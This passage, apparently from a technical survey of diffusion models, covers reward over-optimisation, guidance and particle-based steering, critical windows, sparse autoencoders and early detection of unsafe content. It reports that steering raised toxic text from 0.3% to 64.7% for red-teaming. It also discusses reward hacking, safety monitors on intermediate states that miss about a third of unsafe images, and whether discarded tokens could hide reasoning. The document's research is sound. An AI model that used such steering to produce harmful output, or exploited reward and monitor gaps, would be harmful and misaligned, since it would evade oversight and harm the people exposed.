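FUDOKI's image results are clearer, though the effect is small. Training on GenEval with no KL penalty improved five other scores and slightly lowered the aesthetic score. With a small penalty, the GenEval score was the same, 0.93, and most of the other scores were higher. A model that generates discrete tokens by denoising can therefore still lose quality that the reward doesn't measure as its reward rises.

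There is no strong reason to expect diffusion language models to be safer in this respect, since a flawed reward favours the same texts whatever the order of generation. Evidence may be lacking because few people have looked. Most studies reward answers that a program can check, then report accuracy on similar tasks. A direct test would be to train Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma on the same flawed reward, measuring quality separately.

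## Steering the output during denoising

Reward training changes a model's weights, but developers can also steer each output during generation without changing them. Diffusion models suit this because each denoising step produces a rough draft of the whole output, either a predicted clean image or a predicted token at every position. A reward model built for finished outputs can score that draft, and the developer can then adjust the next state or abandon the trajectory.

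Partway through generation, an autoregressive model has only a prefix instead of such a draft. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) cite two workarounds from earlier research on language models. One limits the reward to what a short look ahead can measure, and the other trains extra functions to estimate how a prefix will score once complete.

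### Classifier and classifier-free guidance

Guidance alters the model's prediction at every denoising step. It uses the score, $\nabla \log p(x_t)$, the direction in which the probability of a noisy image $x_t$ rises fastest. A diffusion model already estimates the score as $-\hat{\epsilon}/s_t$, where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the noise it predicts and $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise at step $t$.

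Classifier guidance adds a second network that recognises a condition $c$, such as "dog", in noisy images. The sampler then follows

$$\nabla \log p(x_t) + w\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

At $w = 1$, Bayes' rule makes this the score of images that satisfy $c$. A larger weight exaggerates the condition.

Classifier-free guidance gets the same effect from the generator alone. Bayes' rule gives $\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$, so a model that can predict both with and without the prompt needs no classifier. Written in terms of the predicted clean image, with $\varnothing$ for no prompt, the guided prediction is

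$$\hat{x}_0^{\,w} = \hat{x}_0(\varnothing) + w\,\big[\hat{x}_0(c) - \hat{x}_0(\varnothing)\big]$$

In one dimension, suppose samples in general are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, while samples that satisfy the condition are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The two scores are $-x$ and $1 - x$. With $w = 3$, the guided score is $-x + 3[(1 - x) - (-x)] = 3 - x$. This is the score of a normal distribution with mean 3, so guidance overshoots the conditional mean of 1. Half of the guided samples lie above 3, compared with 2.3% of the samples that satisfy the condition.

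Guidance is meant to sample clean data from a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)^w\, p(x)^{1-w}$. Exact sampling would require the score of that distribution after noise has been added, at each step. The sampler instead combines the scores of $p(x \mid c)$ and $p(x)$ after noise has been added to each separately, which generally gives a different score.

The example above is an exception because the two variances are equal. Suppose instead that both means are 0 and the condition reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5. At $w = 3$, the intended variance is $1/(3/0.5 - 2/1) = 0.25$. At the noise level where $a_t^2 = s_t^2 = 0.5$, the intended distribution with noise added has a variance of 0.625, but the guided score is that of a distribution with a variance of 0.5. A deterministic sampler that follows the guided scores from pure noise in very small steps ends with a variance of 0.125, half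 the intended value.

### Steering with particles

Developers can also replace $\log p(c \mid x_t)$ with a reward and follow its gradient. This requires a differentiable reward and a continuous state, which rules out object counters and masked text. Particle methods, or sequential Monte Carlo, have neither requirement. They run several trajectories (the particles) at once and shift computation from the unpromising ones to the promising ones.

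Singhal and colleagues' version, Feynman-Kac steering, aims for the distribution $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0, c)}$, which is also the optimum of reward training under a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/\lambda$. It works like this:

1. Start $k$ trajectories from independent noise and denoise them to a checkpoint.
2. Estimate each trajectory's final reward, usually by scoring its predicted clean image.
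3. Turn the estimates into weights, called potentials.
4. Draw $k$ trajectories with replacement in proportion to their weights, so that good ones multiply and bad ones disappear.
5. Denoise to the next checkpoint and repeat, then return the finished sample with the highest reward.

The potentials along a trajectory must multiply to $e^{\lambda r(x_0, c)}$. One choice is the exponential of $\lambda$ times the change in estimated reward since the last checkpoint. Another uses the highest estimate so far and adjusts the last potential to keep the product correct. With any valid choice, the samples approach the intended distribution as $k$ grows.

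Real runs use few particles. Singhal and colleagues used four, with $\lambda = 10$. If the four have estimated rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the potential is $e^{\lambda r}$, the best one receives 83% of the weight. After one round of resampling, there is a 48% chance that all four survivors are copies of it. Copies can separate again only if the sampler adds fresh noise. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow matching with either deterministic or random steps, but copies stay identical if the steps are deterministic.

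The table shows GenEval scores with ImageReward as the reward. The last column gives scores for publicly available versions of the same models, fine-tuned with DDPO for the 1.4 model and DPO for the others.

| Stable Diffusion version | One sample | Best of 4 | Particles, $k = 4$ | Fine-tuned, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.437 |
| 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.467 |
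| 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | – |
| XL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.581 |

Steered version 2.1 beats XL, a model about three times its size, and takes 9.1 seconds to XL's 11.5. But generating four images and keeping the best gives 77% to 97% of the improvement from steering. The comparison with fine-tuning is also less decisive than it looks because the fine-tuned models learned from other rewards or preference data. They also generate one image per request, while steering generates four.

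Particles help much more when the desired property is rare. To support red-teaming, which means provoking bad behaviour to study it, Singhal and colleagues steered a masked text model towards toxic language. The model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time without steering and 64.7% of the time with eight particles. Eight independent samples would include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time, so even perfect selection among finished texts would succeed far less often. On GenEval, the models already succeed about half the time, which leaves little for particles to add.

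### Estimating the reward early

Early in denoising, the predicted clean image is a blurry average of the possible final images, and its reward can differ greatly from their average reward. Suppose an early state will end at either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the distance from zero. Every finished sample has a reward of 1, but the predicted sample is 0 and has a reward of 0. Most reward models also weren't trained on blurry images.

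This is a problem because layout settles early, so steering has to influence the largest decisions when estimates of their value are least reliable. Later steps also cannot recover a good trajectory that resampling has removed. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) likewise notes that, in both image and text diffusion, most partial trajectories reveal little about whether they will end with a high reward. Singhal and colleagues resampled for the first time after 20 of 100 steps, then every 20 steps. This skips the least reliable estimates but leaves the first fifth of the trajectory unsteered.

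Finishing each trajectory and scoring the result gives a more accurate estimate. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) does this at 51 evenly spaced times. If the completions use the same step size as the main run, this adds about 25 full trajectories of computation per particle. That is practical for the simple mathematical distribution used in the experiment. For large image models, a critic trained on noisy states requires less computation, and Liang and colleagues allow such a critic to weight the particles in their sequential Monte Carlo baseline.

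Several 2026 methods try to avoid the completions. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, first generate rough finished samples $x_0^j$ in a few steps and score them. Bayes' rule then estimates the future reward of any noisy state by weighting those samples by how likely each is to turn into that state when noise is added:

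$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big] \approx \frac{\sum_j q(x_t \mid x_0^j)\, e^{\lambda r(x_0^j)}}{\sum_j q(x_t \mid x_0^j)}$$

Here $q$ is the Gaussian corruption process, so the gradient has a simple formula that doesn't require backpropagating through the reward model. On Stable Diffusion XL, the method reached the same GenEval score as the latest gradient guidance method 9.5 times as fast. However, the formula can only steer towards outcomes that resemble one of the rough samples.

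*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also needs no completions. It selects among samples during denoising and turns the selection into a guidance signal, instead of discarding all but one sample at the end. Its motivation is that best-of-$n$ and sequential Monte Carlo use many samples to produce one output, so they mainly suit applications that deliver only one.

### Over-optimised rewards without training

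A frozen model can still produce outputs that exploit a reward. Singhal and colleagues compared gradient guidance with particle-based steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ImageReward as the reward for both.

| Method | ImageReward (the target) | GenEval | HPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.187 | 0.44 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 |
| Particles, $k = 4$ | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.263 | 8.1 |
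| Both | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 | 55 |

Gradient guidance more than tripled the ImageReward score it targeted, while the other two scores hardly moved. Neither got worse, so this isn't strictly reward hacking, but most of the gain seems specific to ImageReward. One explanation, from *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025), is that methods that search over pixels or compressed images can satisfy the reward with meaningless noise. The paper's method instead searches over the text embedding of an empty prompt.

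Choosing among finished samples limits this danger. Picking the best of four samples can make any type of flaw at most four times as common, so a one-in-a-million flaw stays very rare. Repeated resampling removes that limit. In the toxicity experiment, resampling the particles made toxic text more than 200 times as common, and the same search could find rare outputs that a reward model wrongly scores highly. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists both reward hacking and extra computation as drawbacks of reward-guided sampling.

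*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes DAS, a sequential Monte Carlo method, as regularising against over-optimised rewards. The paper's own method takes the steering signal from a pair of models, one before and one after reward training, and applies it to a stronger model. This reuses earlier training, but would presumably also pass on any reward hacking the trained model had learned.

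### Guidance for text

Gradients cannot pass through discrete tokens, so exact classifier guidance has to weight each possible change by the classifier's score for the resulting text. With 256 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, the classifier has to score about 26 million candidate texts to guide a one-token change. Particle methods need to score only the texts that the model proposes.

Classifier-free guidance is much easier to carry over. According to Yang and colleagues, LLaDA popularised a version that runs the model once with the prompt and once with the prompt masked. It then extrapolates between the two sets of logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. For a token $v$ this gives

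$$p_w(v) \propto p(v \mid c)^{w}\; p(v \mid \varnothing)^{1-w}$$

Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the prompt, and 0.8 and 0.2 without it. At $w = 3$, guidance raises the second token's probability to 0.83, although the first was more likely both with and without the prompt. This happens because guidance favours the token that the prompt made relatively more likely. Guidance does not require denoising, since an autoregressive model can also predict its next token with and without the prompt.

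Sigma, the continuous model, applies the formula to predicted embeddings. Its unguided branch drops the prompt and all earlier blocks, leaving only the current block. The model needed no special training for this, because its training texts were packed together and the first block often began mid-document. Running both branches in one pass adds less than 5% to the time per step when serving one user.

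Yang and colleagues combine guidance with a score temperature $\tau$, by which they divide the predicted noise. In the first Gaussian example, with a weight of 3 and a temperature of 0.3, the target distribution would have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.3. The table shows their tests on a 3-billion-parameter Sigma trained without the embedding penalty. The DDPM runs used 256 steps per block and no score temperature, and the DDIM runs used 64 steps and $\tau = 0.3$.

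| Guidance | GSM8K, DDPM | HumanEval, DDPM | GSM8K, DDIM | HumanEval, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 13.2 | 68.2 | 42.9 |
| On logits, best weight | 76.8 | 29.7 | 83.5 | 53.8 |
| On embeddings, best weight | 82.4 | 47.0 | 83.2 | 56.2 |

Much of this gain comes from sharper predictions rather than closer adherence to the prompt. Without guidance, lowering the token-prediction temperature to 0.2 raised the first GSM8K score from 52.4 to 79.1, about 90% of the best improvement. Autoregressive models get similar sharpening from always choosing the most likely token, as Sigma's autoregressive baselines did. The settings also came from sweeps on benchmarks the paper reports, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

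Too much guidance reduces accuracy. On HumanEval with DDIM, accuracy peaked at a weight of 4, then fell to 43.7 at 12 and 31.2 at 16, well below the unguided model. Sharpening also reduces variety. With one attempt per problem on MBPP, a coding benchmark, Sigma did best at a score temperature of 0.1. When a single success was enough to solve a problem, the best temperature rose as the number of attempts grew towards 256, reaching 1, which means no sharpening.

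Guidance can work without a prompt by steering away from the predictions of a worse version of the same model. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) get the worse prediction from a small network attached to an early layer, which avoids a second full pass through the model. On the text model ELF-L, this cut perplexity (how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text; lower is better) from 38 to 23 at the same variety of words. Perplexity measures fluency, not whether the text makes sense, and one guided sample contains the contradictory phrase "more wealthy low-income families".

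### Fixed passages and revisable tokens

A diffusion language model can fill a gap between two fixed passages. With masked diffusion, the developer puts both passages in the input sequence and fills the gap with mask tokens. The model then predicts the missing tokens using the text on both sides, much as it does in training. Dieleman lists infilling and constrained generation among the early attractions of text diffusion, before researchers turned to matching autoregressive models on raw performance.

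Constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens as an autoregressive model writes, lacks this kind of control. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which writes "A A" or "B B" equally often, must produce B as its second token. An autoregressive model chooses its first token before the constraint applies, so half the time it writes A and is then forced to produce "A B", which it would never otherwise write. A masked model conditions on the fixed B from the start, so it always fills in B for the first token. An autoregressive model can do the same if it has been trained to fill gaps with the later passage placed in the prompt.

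Newer designs weaken the advantage. DiffusionGemma and Sigma generate text block by block and can't use text from later blocks, so a fixed ending helps only if it falls within the current block, which is 256 tokens for DiffusionGemma and 32 for Sigma. DiffusionGemma also has no mask to separate fixed tokens from noise, so the sampler would have to restore the fixed passage after every step. The length of the gap is also a problem for any canvas with a set number of positions. The Information Extraction and Synthesis Lab lists filling gaps of any length and revising earlier decisions as research goals.

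Revision matters for steering because a reward or constraint may reveal a mistake only after the model has made it. DiffusionGemma and Sigma can still correct the mistake within the current block, but guidance on a standard masked model can only steer the remaining tokens to compensate for it.

Yang and colleagues tested whether it helps to commit to tokens later. Sigma denoised 32 tokens at a time but kept only the first few, then replaced the rest with fresh noise and moved the window forward. Total computation stayed about the same, at 256 steps for every 32 tokens kept. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 63.9 over six maths and coding benchmarks when it kept all 32 tokens, 65.6 when it kept 16 and 67.0 when it kept 8. With only 32 steps per 32 tokens kept, keeping 8 tokens at a time left 8 steps per window, and the average fell from 60.5 to 57.8. Committing later therefore helps only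 when each window still gets enough steps, and it makes generation more left-to-right.

### Comparison with autoregressive methods

Prompting takes the least compute of any form of control for either kind of model, because it needs only one generation and no reward model. Guidance can strengthen a prompt's effect but adds no information to the prompt. A reward can specify things that a prompt can't, at least for models that don't follow instructions.

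Best-of-$n$ also works for both kinds of model. Singhal and colleagues compared it with particle-based steering on SSD-LM, a continuous text diffusion model, using a trigram language model as the reward. GPT-2 Medium is an autoregressive model the same size as SSD-LM. Acceptability is the share of texts that a grammar classifier accepts.

| Model and method | Perplexity | Acceptability | Distinct three-word sequences |
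|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, one sample | 14.1 | 87.6% | 94% |
| SSD-LM, one sample | 23.2 | 68.3% | 92% |
| SSD-LM, one sample, 10 times the steps | 18.8 | 76.6% | 90% |
| SSD-LM, best of 4 | 15.9 | 71.9% | 89% |
| SSD-LM, best of 8 | 13.9 | 76.8% | 89% |
| SSD-LM, particles, $k = 4$ | 14.1 | 77.4% | 88% |

Steering with four particles worked better than using ten times as many denoising steps, and took less than half the computation. Across two diffusion models and three rewards, it beat best-of-four on the targeted measure in all six cases and best-of-eight in two. Steering during denoising was therefore worth a little less than doubling the number of samples. Best-of-$n$ reduced the variety of word sequences about as much as steering did, which suggests that the reward caused most of the loss in variety.

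None of this gave the diffusion model an advantage over the autoregressive one. Four steered trajectories matched the perplexity of a single GPT-2 Medium sample, but they took at least 2,000 passes through the network to write 50 tokens, while GPT-2 needs 50. The perplexities came from a larger GPT-2 model, which may favour text from GPT-2 Medium, but that text was also more often grammatically acceptable. When grammar was the reward, the steered model's text was acceptable more often than GPT-2's, at 95.7%. Singhal and colleagues did not apply best-of-$n$ to GPT-2, which could have generated about 40 samples in the same number of passes.

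## What intermediate states reveal in image diffusion models

People can also look at the rough draft image that reward models score during steering. Researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, while the image is still mostly noise. Either method could help an overseer notice unwanted content or bias before the image is finished.

### The predicted clean image

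For a model that predicts the noise, rearranging the corruption formula gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - s_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{a_t}$$

The network learns to predict the average noise given $x_t$ and the prompt, as Lei and Yao note in *SharedSAE* (2026). For a given $x_t$, the clean image depends linearly on the noise, so the predicted noise gives an estimate of the average clean image. If half the possible images have a dog on the left and half have it on the right, the estimate shows a faint dog on both sides. The estimate sharpens as denoising rules out possibilities.

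The estimate is also less accurate early in sampling because dividing by a small $a_t$ magnifies errors. At $a_t = 0.1$, an error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the predicted image. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt, so a guided estimate is no longer a true average.

Most current models denoise a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Running the full decoder at every step takes a lot of time and memory. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the decoder with a linear formula fitted to as few as 100 examples. The formula produced a recognisable picture of 128 × 128 pixels and cut decoding time in the paper's test from 8.1 seconds to 0.2.

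### Critical windows

Some features of an image, such as the type of object, settle within a narrow range of noise levels called a critical window. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose cat images cluster around +100 and dog images around −100, each cluster has a variance of 1, and $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$. After noising, the clusters are centred on $\pm 100\,a_t$ and still have a variance of 1. The probability that a noisy value came from a cat is

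$$P(\text{cat} \mid x_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-200\,a_t x_t}}$$

We can locate the window by adding noise to a cat sample, denoising it with fresh randomness and checking whether the result is still a cat. The table gives the exact probabilities for this example and the predicted clean value when $x_t$ is at the centre of the noisy cat cluster.

| $a_t$ | Centres of the noisy clusters | Predicted clean value | Still a cat |
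|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | ±3 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | ±2 | 100 | 97% |
| 0.01 | ±1 | 76 | 78% |
| 0.005 | ±0.5 | 24 | 60% |
| 0.001 | ±0.1 | 1 | 50.5% |

Almost all of the change happens while the noisy clusters partly overlap. During this period, the predicted clean value is a blend, such as 76, that resembles neither a real cat nor a real dog.

If the clusters were ten times as far apart, the same window would occur at values of $a_t$ ten times smaller. On the scale of $-\ln a_t$, the window lies around $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and its width doesn't depend on how far apart the clusters are. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that the width doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either. The number of denoising steps in the window depends on the sampler's noise schedule.

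*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) extended the theory to many clusters at different distances. In one example, four clusters lie at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. A sample that is given a little noise and then denoised returns to its own cluster. With more noise it may end up in the neighbouring cluster, and with enough noise in any of the four. Generation starts from high noise and removes it, so the pair a sample belongs to is settled before the cluster within that pair. The theory assumes a perfectly trained model and well-separated clusters. It fits features such as object type better than features such as colour, which vary continuously.

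Li and Chen then looked for critical windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars in 500 steps, added between 350 and 490 steps' worth of noise, and denoised them again. They used CLIP, an image-text model, to check whether each feature still matched the original. The share of cars with the same background fell by 25 percentage points between 480 and 490 steps of noise, and the share with the same size fell by 15 points between 470 and 490. The share with the same colour fell less sharply, mainly between 450 and 470. Background and size are therefore mostly settled in the first 30 steps of generation, and colour in the next 20.

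These windows show how much noise it takes to erase a feature, which isn't quite the same as showing when the model determines that feature. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and starting noise fix every feature before the first step. *Blink of an eye* also derives critical windows for token-by-token generation, so they aren't unique to denoising.

### From attention maps to sparse autoencoders

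An older way to look inside image models uses their cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the network. At each location in the image, these layers give every word of the prompt a weight. Plotting one word's weights produces a map of where that word influences the image. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes earlier work that used such maps to locate objects and control layout. The maps cover only words in the prompt, so they reveal little about anything the model adds unprompted.

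Sparse autoencoders, which came from research on language models, don't have this restriction. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

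$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b))\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j f_j$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores thousands of candidate features. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $f_j$ of the remaining features. Training minimises the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ and needs no labels. After training, researchers identify what a feature represents by looking at the images and locations where it is strongest. To test whether it affects the output, they add a multiple of $f_j$ to the activation during generation, or subtract it.

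Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied this method to SDXL Turbo, an image model that can generate a picture in one step. They trained autoencoders with 5,120 features on the changes that each of four blocks makes to the activations. One block appears to influence composition, another to add local detail, and a third to supply colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth is unclear.

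To measure the effect of these features, Surkov and colleagues generated two images from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the animal was a pig or a bunny. They then moved the features of one animal into the other's generation. In eight of nine types of edit, sparse features brought the image closer to the new prompt than individual neurons did for the same amount of change to the image. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Copying the raw activations across was also highly effective, so the main benefit of sparse features is finer control.

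Without further training, the autoencoders also worked on SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo was distilled. This suggests that distillation preserves many of the original model's features.

### Features during denoising

Tinaz and colleagues studied how features develop in Stable Diffusion 1.4, training separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They labelled each feature with the objects that usually appear where it is active, then used the labels to predict where each object would be in the finished image.

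Layout was partly predictable from the first step, when the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable. Predicted and actual object regions had an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of about 0.26. For two regions of equal size, that means about 41% of each lies inside the other. This figure is hard to judge alone because always guessing the centre of the image would also achieve some overlap.

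Information about the layout must exist at this point, because the experiment used the deterministic DDIM sampler. A simple method can extract some of it with surprising ease.

The interventions give stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. In a separate test, they added features for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting across the whole image. They counted a style edit as successful if CLIP rated the edited image as any closer to the target than the original.

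| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

Chance is 25% in the first column and could be around 50% in the second, because any increase counts. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed only fine texture. The layout comparison is somewhat unfair, since the early edits used a strength setting ten times that of the middle ones. More strength might not have helped the middle edits, though, which already distorted the image.

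The same concept can also rely on different features at different steps. Lei and Yao trained one autoencoder on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL so that they could compare features directly. In the block that matters most early on, the overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the trajectory. Activity also shifted towards later blocks. Surkov and colleagues found that features overlap heavily between consecutive steps for most of the process. The two results are compatible because small changes at each step can add up to a large one.

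How closely features are tied to particular steps also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) sampled activations at six points in the trajectory, removed whatever a linear formula could predict from the previous point, and trained an autoencoder on the remainder. Of the resulting features, 64% had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% after ordinary training on the same trajectories.

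This method can help identify when a change occurred during generation. Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, and compared the result with a run that kept the original prompt. The five features that changed most identified the time of the switch in 60% of 1,160 cases, against 25% by chance. The ordinary autoencoder did no better than chance.

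### Predicting unwanted content

An overseer could stop a generation as soon as its intermediate states look unsafe. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts. The unsafe examples came from I2P, a collection of prompts about violence, sex, self-harm and other sensitive subjects, and the harmless ones were ordinary photo captions. The last column shows how many harmless prompts the classifier flags when set to catch 95% of the unsafe ones.

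| Step (of 50) | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 26% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 54% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 42% |
| 35 | 87.6% | 30% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 21% |

Accuracy is highest at step 5, when the image is least developed, probably because the labels describe the prompts rather than the finished images. Early on, the predicted noise may mainly reflect the prompt, so the classifier could be separating two styles of prompt. Many I2P prompts don't lead to explicit images. When Lei and Yao ran the roughly 4,700 prompts through SDXL, a nudity detector flagged 139 images, although I2P also covers other kinds of harm.

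Even at step 5, false alarms would be a serious problem. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, the classifier would catch 95 of them but also flag about 2,600 harmless ones.

FlowGuard is a better test because its labels come from the finished images, and people labelled the test set. It decodes the noisy state with the linear formula, filters out fine detail and passes the result to an image classifier. At step 20 of 50, its accuracy was 86% to 91% on the five image models used in training and 74% to 89% on four others. Existing image-safety tools were mostly close to chance at that step, and one flagged every picture. FlowGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both missed images and false alarms, rose from 0.75 early in denoising to 0.95 at the end.

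Stopping at step 20 would skip 60% of the denoising steps, but on SDXL, FlowGuard would miss about a third of the unsafe images, so the finished image still needs to be checked. FlowGuard could probably be more accurate at early steps if it decoded the predicted clean image, which has the model's noise estimate removed. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes a detector that uses the network's own intermediate outputs from early steps. That detector works with only one type of model, while FlowGuard needs only a new linear decoder for each type.

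### Locating bias and making targeted edits

Critical windows can show when a socially sensitive feature settles. Li and Chen generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then noised and denoised them. CLIP's gender classification matched the original more than 80% of the time after 80 of 100 steps of noise, but only about half the time after 84. Gender therefore settles within a few steps, and a developer could concentrate corrections there, though Li and Chen didn't test this. The window doesn't show whether the model generates one gender more often, which requires counting the finished images.

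Sparse features allow more specific edits. When Lei and Yao suppressed ten features per block, the number of images the nudity detector flagged fell from 139 to 1. But removing a concept can also affect related ones. One feature responds to the bodies of horses, cats and dogs, so suppressing it to remove horses could also alter cats and dogs. Removing a horse or motorcycle sometimes produced a person with a similar outline, because the coarse layout had already settled. Removing a green truck left its colour in the background. Styles were harder to remove than objects because they involve many features spread across the whole image.

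### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders capture only part of the network's activity. Lei and Yao's autoencoder accounts for about 60% of the variation in its training activations, and an unwanted concept could lie in the rest. The features found for a concept also depend on the starting noise. When Lei and Yao repeated their search with different noise, about seven of the top ten features stayed the same on average.

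Recognising a feature doesn't explain why the model used it. A heatmap may show a man forming in the technician portrait, but not whether the prompt, the starting noise or an association from training led to him. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows when and where a feature changes but doesn't establish its meaning or causal role.

Circuit tracing is meant to fill this gap by identifying how features in one layer activate features in the next. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted the technique from language models to diffusion transformers and tested the proposed pathways by intervening on them. Some interventions achieved edits that changing a single feature could not. The pathways also showed that the network relied mainly on the prompt in early steps and on the developing image in later ones. This fits the suspicion that safety classifiers applied at very early steps rely largely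 on information from the prompt.

One-step generators produce no intermediate images, but the activations within their single pass can still be inspected. Surkov and colleagues found that in SDXL Turbo, composition comes before texture and style across the layers, much as it does across the steps of a multi-step model. Any early warning about the output would have to come from activations partway through the pass.

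## What intermediate states reveal in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also produce drafts that people can inspect before the output is finished. Engels and colleagues ask whether people can read each intermediate state, which they call variable transparency, and whether the states explain how the model reached its output, which they call algorithmic transparency. A model could have variable transparency without algorithmic transparency, for example if every draft were plain English but nobody could tell which words had led to which.

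Most of the work on the first question concerns DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors, because the tokens and masks that LLaDA passes between steps are already readable.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Each self-conditioning vector starts as a weighted average over a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so it could mix far more possibilities than anyone could list. Engels and colleagues tested how many of them DiffusionGemma needs. At every position and step, they kept the most likely tokens at their original probabilities and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. If $K$ is the set of kept tokens, $q_v$ the probability of token $v$ and $e_v$ its embedding, the average becomes

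$$s' = \sum_{v \in K} q_v e_v + \Big(1 - \sum_{v \in K} q_v\Big)\,\bar{e}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the unweighted average embedding of the discarded tokens. It is almost the same at every position, so the second term passes the amount of leftover probability to the next step, but not which tokens had it.

They tested the modified model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It matched the unmodified model's scores when it kept the top 8 tokens at each position, or every token with a probability above 0.03. Stricter cutoffs tended to lower the scores. At most 33 tokens at a position can have a probability above 0.03, and only one does when the model is confident.

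The reduced state is a short list of tokens, each with its exact probability. The experiment shows that the model can work without the rest of the distribution, but it doesn't test whether the probabilities need to be exact.

### What the remaining tokens are

A short list of tokens would still be hard to interpret if the tokens were unrelated to the text, so Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text. They counted an intermediate token as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or up to 10 positions away, or if it was among the 50 tokens with embeddings closest to one of those final tokens.

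With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fit these categories even in the first denoising steps. Chance can't account for this, because for any position the categories cover at most 21 × 51 = 1,071 tokens, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. Common words such as "the" would match by chance more often than that. Most of what passes between steps is therefore guesses about the words that will end up at or near each position.

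The top-8 cut left many more tokens unexplained, especially in later steps. Once the model gives one token nearly all the probability, arbitrary tokens with tiny probabilities fill the other seven places. These tokens are probably noise, though Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. They can't matter much for benchmark scores, which held up under the 0.03 cut that removes them. The experiment also forced the model to run all 48 steps, including many late ones that ordinary generation would skip.

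### One token per position

In August 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment with stricter cuts and found that the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. They then made the sampler gentler, with 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and an entropy budget of 0.02 instead of 0.1. With these settings, the model still performed well when they kept only the most likely token at each position.

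The loops resemble those that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* found before the second stage of training, when the model had too few steps. The researchers suggest that the cut gave the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, without removing anything needed to solve the problems. However, the gentler sampler accepts fewer tokens per pass and can take twice as many passes, so the model can rely more on the readable canvas. At the default speed, the alternative tokens may still help keep generation stable.

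### Tasks that use the alternatives

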